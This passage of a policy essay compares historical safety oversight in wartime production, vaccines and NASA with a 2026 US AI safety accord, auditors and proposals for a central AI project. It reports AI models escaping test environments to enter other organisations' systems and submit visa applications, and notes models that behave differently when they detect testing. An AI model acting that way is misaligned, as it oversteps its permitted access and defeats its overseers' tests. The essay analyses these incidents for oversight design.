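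A defect that shows up quickly gives officials less room to argue. The Public Health Service acted on Cutter's vaccine within days, whereas shipyards did little about asbestos, whose harm took years to appear. But quick detection was not enough at Lockland, where a gauge could show within minutes that a gear was the wrong size. The inspectors already knew that many parts were bad, and they needed a superior who would act on what they knew. With plutonium, the doctors set limits even though its harm is as slow to appear as that of asbestos.

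Outsiders who can see the evidence and publish it make a check harder to ignore. The Army cut Lockland's rating only after senators had sworn testimony, and the government made the monitoring board's complaint about AstraZeneca public within a day. But Richard Feynman got uranium storage changed at Oak Ridge in secret, by warning that Los Alamos would not vouch for the plant's safety. The government had published good advice on asbestos, but nobody enforced it, and openness did little for the pipe coverers.

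None of the five explains every case. But wherever a check survived, a particular person would have faced consequences for overruling it. An Army officer who ignored Feynman would have had to answer for an accident. FDA's commissioner refused to weaken the vaccine guidance partly because any change would become public. At Lockland, an officer could side with Wright against an inspector without consequences for himself until the senators arrived. Publication, advance rules and an outside reporting line all make it riskier to overrule someone, which would explain why each of them works some of the time. But this explanation comes from these same cases, so it needs to be tested on a different one.

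### Three theories of how safety slips

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and later worked on the inquiry into the loss of Columbia in 2003. Before each accident, the same kind of damage had recurred for years. Hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. The design specifications allowed neither. Vaughan (2006), in a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, describes how engineers inspected the first damage to the seals, calculated that the design could tolerate more, and kept flying. They then used every safe return as evidence for the next decision. She calls this the normalization of deviance. The people involved come to believe that the fault is harmless, so it can happen without anyone knowingly taking a gamble.

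Her theory predicts that formal reviews will approve the fault too, since the reviewers depend on the project's own analysis. This fits the yellow fever vaccine well, as the Rockefeller scientists knew about the earlier jaundice but took comfort from their strain's good record in Colombia. The theory fits Lockland and Bayview badly, because people in both places recognised the problem and managers went ahead anyway. The technicians who faked hardness tests at Lockland knew what the real tests might show, and Bayview's auditors were still reporting serious faults in November 2020.

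Vaughan also describes a change in the burden of proof. On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites discussed whether the cold would stop the seals from working. Managers normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but that night the worried engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They didn't have enough data, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Lockland's inspectors were in much the same position whenever Wright appealed a rejection. In 2020, by contrast, the vaccine companies had to prove their case to FDA. The burden of proof is useful to check in any program, because an outsider can find out who bears it far more easily than what the staff have come to regard as normal.

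The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was more interested in ordinary work than in any one bad decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured staff working inside three boundaries: where the organisation runs out of money, where people have too much work, and where the work stops being safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both push the work toward the third. Rasmussen expected extra layers of protection to decay under this pressure, because when one layer fails, the others hide the failure.

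A made-up example shows how lapsed checks can go unnoticed. Suppose one batch in 100 is bad, and each of three independent checks misses a tenth of the bad batches. One batch in 100,000 will be bad and get through. If two of the checks lapse, the figure rises a hundredfold, to one in 1,000. But the plant still has an 82 percent chance (0.999^200) of shipping its next 200 batches without a bad one, so its managers would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

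Lockland's rating is an example of such decay, since the plant kept its "A" after the man who had earned it left. But welding at the shipyards improved in 1943 while deliveries more than doubled. Rasmussen's model can account for this, because he thought safety campaigns could counter the drift for as long as someone kept them up. A theory that allows for both decay and recovery is hard to prove wrong, though. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of his idea, reproduces the drift he described, which shows that the argument is consistent but not that real factories behave this way.

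His practical advice is easier to test. He wanted organisations to show people where the safety boundary is, and warned that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel". In 1955 the government's monitoring of polio vaccine left out the failed batches. FDA closed that gap for Covid-19 vaccines.

Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, was more pessimistic. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems have so many parts, so tightly linked, that small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody can foresee or stop in time. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, and he thought extra safety devices could make them more likely by adding complexity.

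Most of the failures in the table, such as a forged report or a moldy factory, can be explained without Perrow's theory. At Bayview, the cross-contaminated batch most resembles the accidents he describes, but it made up only a small part of the lost material. The cracked ships come closer to his description, because hulls broke when cold, brittle steel and a notch occurred together. The two-person rule at Los Alamos somewhat supports his warning about safety measures, since it did not prevent the second fatal accident and put more people at risk from it.

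Vaughan agrees with Perrow that no organisation can prevent every accident, but considers both shuttle losses preventable because warnings had built up over years. The wartime and vaccine cases mostly support her, since someone had usually noticed the problem, or a similar one, before the damage occurred.

### A case from outside the table: Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad in Florida. The Apollo program was racing to land people on the moon before the end of 1969. North American Aviation was building the command module, in which the three men died, and a stage of the moon rocket.

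NASA had known for more than a year that North American was doing poor work. In late 1965 the program's director, General Samuel Phillips, led a review of the company. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told its president that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance". His team reported that the company's inspectors were missing many defects that NASA's inspectors later caught. It also found that the work was late and over budget, and that North American could do it better with fewer people. The team wanted to delay a new incentive contract for the rocket stage until the company had the work under control, but recommended going ahead with one for the spacecraft.

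NASA did not tell Congress about the Phillips review, and senators obtained the report through an unofficial source after the fire. Two of them suspected, in additional views printed with the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), that North American had felt secure because NASA had no other supplier. NASA testified that the problems in the report had nothing to do with the fire. That is hard to check because investigators never established what caused the spark.

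The records are clearer about why the spark was so deadly. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, along with nylon netting, Velcro and other materials that burn fiercely in oxygen. The crew needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* concluded that the organisations running the test had failed to identify it as hazardous. According to *Moonport*, a NASA history, the space center therefore left out the safety procedures it would normally have used. The first firefighters arrived about nine minutes after the crew reported the fire.

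NASA had paid for research on oxygen fires, and in September 1966 a General Electric executive had warned the spacecraft's program manager about fires on the ground, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history. But NASA had used pure oxygen for years in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without such a fire. "It was our blind spot," a NASA engineer admitted in Time's *Space Blind Spot*.

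North American's poor work fits the pattern from the other cases fairly well. The company had no rival for the contract, and no outsider could see the critical report. Rules set in advance did not help, because people could ignore them without penalty. NASA and North American staff were supposed to complete and sign a list of open problems before the test, but they agreed orally to go ahead without it. The spacecraft had also arrived with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made.

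The pattern doesn't explain why the use of pure oxygen went unchallenged, though. Making objections harder to overrule doesn't help if nobody objects, and even the astronauts had not considered this test hazardous. Vaughan's theory fits better, because a run of successes had made a dangerous practice look safe. But the case isn't a perfect example of normalized deviance, since pure oxygen was part of the design.

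The Apollo inquiry resembled the one into the cracked ships. Six of the board's eight members worked for NASA, and Congressman Donald Rumsfeld complained that the agency was investigating itself. The board nevertheless found that "Adequate safety precautions were neither established nor observed for this test". It said much less about management, and Congress brought the Phillips report into the open. This suggests that an agency's own staff can report engineering mistakes frankly, though outsiders may still need to examine its management.

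The fire halted crewed flights. In January 1968 the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences expected the first one to be 17 or 18 months late and put the rise in Apollo's estimated cost at $472 million, about 2 percent of the total, but it did not fault the delay. Astronauts first flew the redesigned spacecraft in October 1968, and two men landed on the moon the following July, within the original deadline. *Chariots for Apollo* points out that the delay gave the lunar lander, the rocket and the computers time to catch up. Because those parts weren't ready either, the halt set the program back less than it seemed to.

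NASA also set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the program. The agency brought in Jerome Lederer from the Flight Safety Foundation to direct the office, and he rewarded staff who admitted mistakes, according to the National Academies' *Jerome Fox Lederer*. Congress created an outside safety panel to advise NASA.

These arrangements weakened over the next two decades. Vaughan reports that by the time of the Challenger accident NASA had cut its safety staff, who relied on the agency for their funding and authority even though they were supposed to check it, and the outside panel inspected too rarely to notice much. The inquiry into that accident recommended a headquarters office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but each center kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they oversaw. Safety staff can lose their independence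 through such funding even when the organisation chart stays the same. In 2003 the outside panel resigned after the Columbia inquiry called it ineffective, and NASA replaced it with nine people who had never worked for the agency, as Flight International reported.

### Limits of the comparison

Nine checks are too few to separate five explanations. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and most of them never occurred. Some of the conditions also tend to occur together. A Senate committee, for example, is both outside production and free to publish, so its success can't show which condition mattered more.

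The record also overrepresents failures, which can distort comparisons. Suppose ten of 50 plants with independent inspectors have a disaster, compared with 20 of 50 plants without them, so inspectors halve the risk. If historians write about every disaster but only one in ten of the plants where nothing happened, they will study ten disasters and four quiet plants in the first group, and 20 disasters and three quiet plants in the second. The apparent disaster rates are then 71 and 87 percent, which makes a large benefit look small. Vaughan makes a related point about NASA, where people judged the reforms that followed Challenger by the loss of Columbia and mostly forgot the accidents those reforms may have prevented.

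Later inquiries also looked for different causes. In another chapter of *NASA Cultures*, the historian Alexander Brown compares the three official reports on NASA's fatal accidents. The 1967 report dealt almost entirely with engineering, the 1986 report added management decisions, and the 2003 report gave social causes the same weight as technical ones. Some of the apparent difference between wartime and recent programs may therefore come from what investigators thought worth recording.

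The FDA's standards in 2020 were much better than those of 1955, but the messenger RNA vaccines also avoided the risk that a factory would fail to kill live virus, because they contained none. No government ran the same program twice with different oversight, so nobody can say how much of the better result came from the rules and how much from the technology.

The table's test is also biased because it counts any halt as a sign of healthy oversight, whether or not stopping was wise. A regulator who stopped everything would do very well. In an emergency, a halt that prevents ten deaths could also delay a product that would have saved a hundred people. Officials set up most of these inquiries to explain a failure, so few investigators asked how many people an earlier halt would have harmed.

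## Which lessons carry over to a state-coordinated AI consortium?

In early December 2026 the United States had a voluntary agreement among six AI companies, a White House task force that met with them, and outside evaluators working inside two of them, but no joint project to build a frontier AI model. This arrangement was much looser than the wartime programs, in which the government ordered the product, paid for it and could compel a firm to make it. But parts of a consortium already existed, because the companies had begun to agree with government officials on common dates for safety controls.

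### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies committed to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the problems found get fixed. The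 monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.

Such break-ins had already happened. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, what happened at OpenAI resembled what happened at Lockland, where people inside the plant had noticed the problem and their superiors did not act on it.

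The accord created no legal requirements, though the signatories left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

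On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that deals with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Trump said the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

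The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts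 work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored the warning.

The accord had no deadlines until the Force met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

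Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company can therefore meet the December hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has nobody free to do the work until spring. The companies had only four weeks to hire auditors. With six of them looking for the same rare specialists in the same month, they could run into the problem that vaccine plants had in 2020, when money could not quickly produce experienced quality-control staff.

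### What the auditor would be checking

Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). This is quality assurance, so an auditor could find every monitor switched on and every alert answered even if the company was monitoring the wrong thing. Wartime steel mills had the same problem when they tested plate honestly but did not test it for brittleness.

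The January standards may not help, because they are internal and each company could write its own. An auditor hired in December will start before some of the standards exist. That could be an advantage if the auditor helps write them, but it would then be reviewing some of its own work.

The reporting line is better than the one at Lockland, where Wright could appeal a rejected part to officers who needed the engines. The auditors' findings go to an independent committee of the board, so the manager responsible for a launch does not have the last word. But a board still has a duty to the company's shareholders, who may want the launch as much as the manager does. Emergent's board rewarded its head of manufacturing despite the warnings about his plant.

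The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let them go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation. The classification societies that certified wartime ships are a fair precedent. They approved welding for large ships based on little experience, but one society's chief surveyor later helped write the report that criticised the yards. An industry body can therefore be frank about the firms it certifies, though in this case the Navy secretary had ordered the inquiry.

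Self-regulation would be stronger if each company had to pay for the others' accidents, as American reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. The accord does not require this. Suppose the six signatories had to split equally any damage beyond the responsible company's insurance coverage. If the damage exceeded that coverage by $60 billion, each would owe $10 billion, so each would want to know how carefully the other five were working.

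### Who can stop work, and who can publish

The table covers the main checks under the accord and the two companies' arrangements with evaluators who work inside them. The accord entries are based on its reported terms.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Power to stop work | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The company | Whatever the company grants | No duty to publish |
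| Outside auditor | The company | None specified | No duty to publish |
| Board committee | The company's board | Could act through the board | No duty to publish |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | None under the accord | A report on AI risk is under way |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced | METR's own reports, with narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | None announced | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays |

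None of these arrangements lets anyone outside a company halt its training run or its release. The order Trump signed in June 2026 gave the federal government no such power either. It lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The review is voluntary, and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

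Trump also gave the Force two jobs that may conflict, keeping America dominant in AI and dealing with the companies on safety. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate agency, largely because of that conflict. In 2020 Peter Marks avoided the same problem by leaving Warp Speed so he could review its vaccines.

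The embedded evaluators have the strongest right to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

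Army inspectors at Lockland also worked inside the plant, but Wright would not let them use its precision instruments, and the public heard nothing until they complained to the Senate. Employee-like access and a right to publish address both problems fairly well. Delaying a report could weaken the right to publish more than redacting it would. If an assessor finds a fault a week before launch and waits a month to publish it, customers will already be using the model when they read the report.

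Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Like those examiners, METR's staff work inside the company, but they have less power. A bank examiner's agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Both companies' arrangements were only weeks old in early December, too new to show how they would work if a serious finding threatened an important release.

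### Three models for a central project

The Genesis Mission Consortium looks more like a traditional public-private consortium. It began in February 2026 and received pledges of $2.4 billion in October. But it exists to apply AI to scientific research, and its members do not build frontier models together, so it offers little evidence about how rival AI companies would behave in a joint project.

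In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Others have called for a Warp Speed or a SEMATECH for AI. The state played very different roles in these three programs, though the proposals based on them can sound alike.

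In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and the product, and a general directed the work. An AI version would put the most capable models under one command. Warp Speed let the companies keep competing, paid them to work faster and had a separate agency decide whether their products were good enough. SEMATECH's members kept making their own chips and shared the cost of better tools.

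Funding like Operation Warp Speed's would have less influence over AI companies than it had over vaccine makers. In 2020, some of that money paid for work that vaccine makers could not justify commercially. Basu reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Neither company needs a subsidy to build larger models. Public money would probably achieve more by funding work that benefits everyone but gives no single company an advantage, such as better tests for dangerous behavior.

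SEMATECH fits that purpose best. Its members were reluctant to share their manufacturing methods but cooperated well on evaluating other firms' machines. AI companies could similarly share tests, security methods and reports of near misses while keeping their training methods private. If companies have to report the failures they caught in time as well as those that did damage, Michael's reporting system could prevent a gap like the one that hid polio vaccine makers' failed batches in 1955.

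SEMATECH is also a warning, because its overseers did not track workers' health when the law did not require them to. A consortium that Congress set up to stay ahead of China could likewise meet every target it reported while nobody measured how well it controlled its models.

### The case for putting one body in charge

A central project could end the race among American companies, which is probably the best safety argument for it. Suppose a thorough safety check takes two months. A company with a one-month lead over its nearest American rival would lose that lead by doing the check. If all the leading American companies belonged to one project, and the nearest foreign rival was six months behind, the project could do the check and still be four months ahead.

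A single project could also guard its models in one place, give every researcher the same incident reports, and give one person clear authority to stop work. Under the accord, a cautious company can pause, but the other five don't have to.

The same arrangement would remove some protections. Pausing AstraZeneca's trial was easier than giving up Bayview because other companies could continue developing vaccines. A government with only one AI project would be reluctant to stop it, especially if officials believed a foreign rival was close. Researchers at separate companies can also find faults in each other's models, though models trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

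Opponents of heavy regulation who trust competition could object that a central project would protect today's leading companies, shut out new ones and slow down useful products. Supporters of much stricter rules might worry that the state would no longer be willing to restrain a program it owned. The wartime record supports the second objection more directly, since the Army overruled its own inspectors at Lockland when it needed engines. Evidence for the first is thinner, because most of these programs were temporary and their contractors went back to competing afterwards.

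### A pause rule and a board that can enforce it

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed seven safety features for a central AI project, including protocols for pausing the work and a board with binding authority, both of which have partial precedents.

Warp Speed's trials had procedures for pausing, and companies used them even when a single volunteer fell ill. The 1976 swine flu program had no such procedures, and vaccination went ahead although the virus had not spread.

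Writing a pause rule for AI is harder, but for some kinds of failure it could be a matter of counting. Suppose a project tests a model on 20,000 tasks and will tolerate one unauthorized attempt to enter another system per 10,000 tasks. A model exactly at that limit would make two attempts on average. The number would vary by chance, and the probability of six or more is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

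A rule to pause at the sixth attempt would stop an acceptable model less than 2 percent of the time. A model five times worse would make ten attempts on average, and the rule would stop it about 93 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. For a failure that could kill many people, the only sensible limit might be zero. Whatever the limit, if the project agreed on it before anyone saw the results, a manager who wanted to continue past it would have to argue openly for breaking the rule.

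A board with binding authority would have more power than the vaccine monitoring boards or the ship inquiry, which could only make recommendations. The closest precedent is the FDA's veto over new vaccines.

An AI board would need more than formal authority. The War Production Board had power over specifications in 1942 but left it to the Army and Navy. The AI board would also need staff who could test the models themselves, and members whom neither the companies nor the president could easily remove for saying no.

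### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA could set a numerical standard for Covid-19 vaccines because everyone agreed on roughly what a working vaccine should do. Nobody has an equivalent test that shows a general-purpose model is safe. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps with a particular cyberattack or refuses a particular request, but people use the same model for millions of purposes, many of which no tester has thought of.

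Factory sampling is also of limited use, because it finds differences between items. All copies of an AI model are identical, so if one copy has a fault, they all do. Testers have to sample situations instead, and rare failures are easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks will find nothing about 90 percent of the time (e^(−0.1)). If customers give the model a billion tasks a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day.

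Even that calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. Unlike vaccines, AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with customers. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could produce false passes like those in the Anaconda wire case, even if no employee cheated.

Unlike a vaccine in a warehouse, an AI model can also cause harm before release. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems while the company was still evaluating them. A review just before launch, like the one in the June order, comes too late to prevent such harm. The experiments that killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin are a closer parallel than the vaccine trials, because the testing itself was dangerous. Los Alamos adopted a separate control room afterwards. The AI equivalent would be strict limits on what a model can reach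 during training and testing, with someone outside the research team to confirm that those limits work.

An AI model is also easier to recall than a vaccine or a ship when a company runs it on its own computers, because the company can switch it off within hours, whereas nobody can take back an injected dose. That advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or if a thief copies them. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, and a recall order would stop only those willing to obey it. A central project would have fewer copies to guard, but a thief who stole one would have the country's best model.

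Wartime shipyards and vaccine makers could speed up without making the threat they faced worse. Faster building at American yards did not lead submarine crews to sink more ships, and Pfizer's early trials did not make the coronavirus spread faster. A crash AI program, however, may prompt a rival government or company to start its own and cut its own safety checks. Both sides could then face more danger than if neither had hurried.

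The Manhattan Project's leaders thought they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project did not slow down. An AI project would need both good intelligence about its rivals and leaders prepared to use any spare time for safety. An agreement with China could reduce the pressure more reliably, but Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

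Secrecy is harder to judge, because AI companies sometimes have good reasons for it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said they had told the government first, and it withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. Two days earlier, officials and the companies had repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Publishing everything would have helped attackers, but without the details outsiders could not check that assessment.

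The Truman Committee handled part of this problem by hearing sensitive testimony in closed sessions and publishing its conclusions. But the committee that had exposed Lockland never examined the Manhattan Project, the most dangerous program of the war. In June 1943 Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to drop his questions about the project's Hanford plant, and Truman agreed. Congress could expect the same request about an AI project with military value. It would be more likely to keep its access if it named the people entitled to inspect the project, and gave them security clearances, before the work began.
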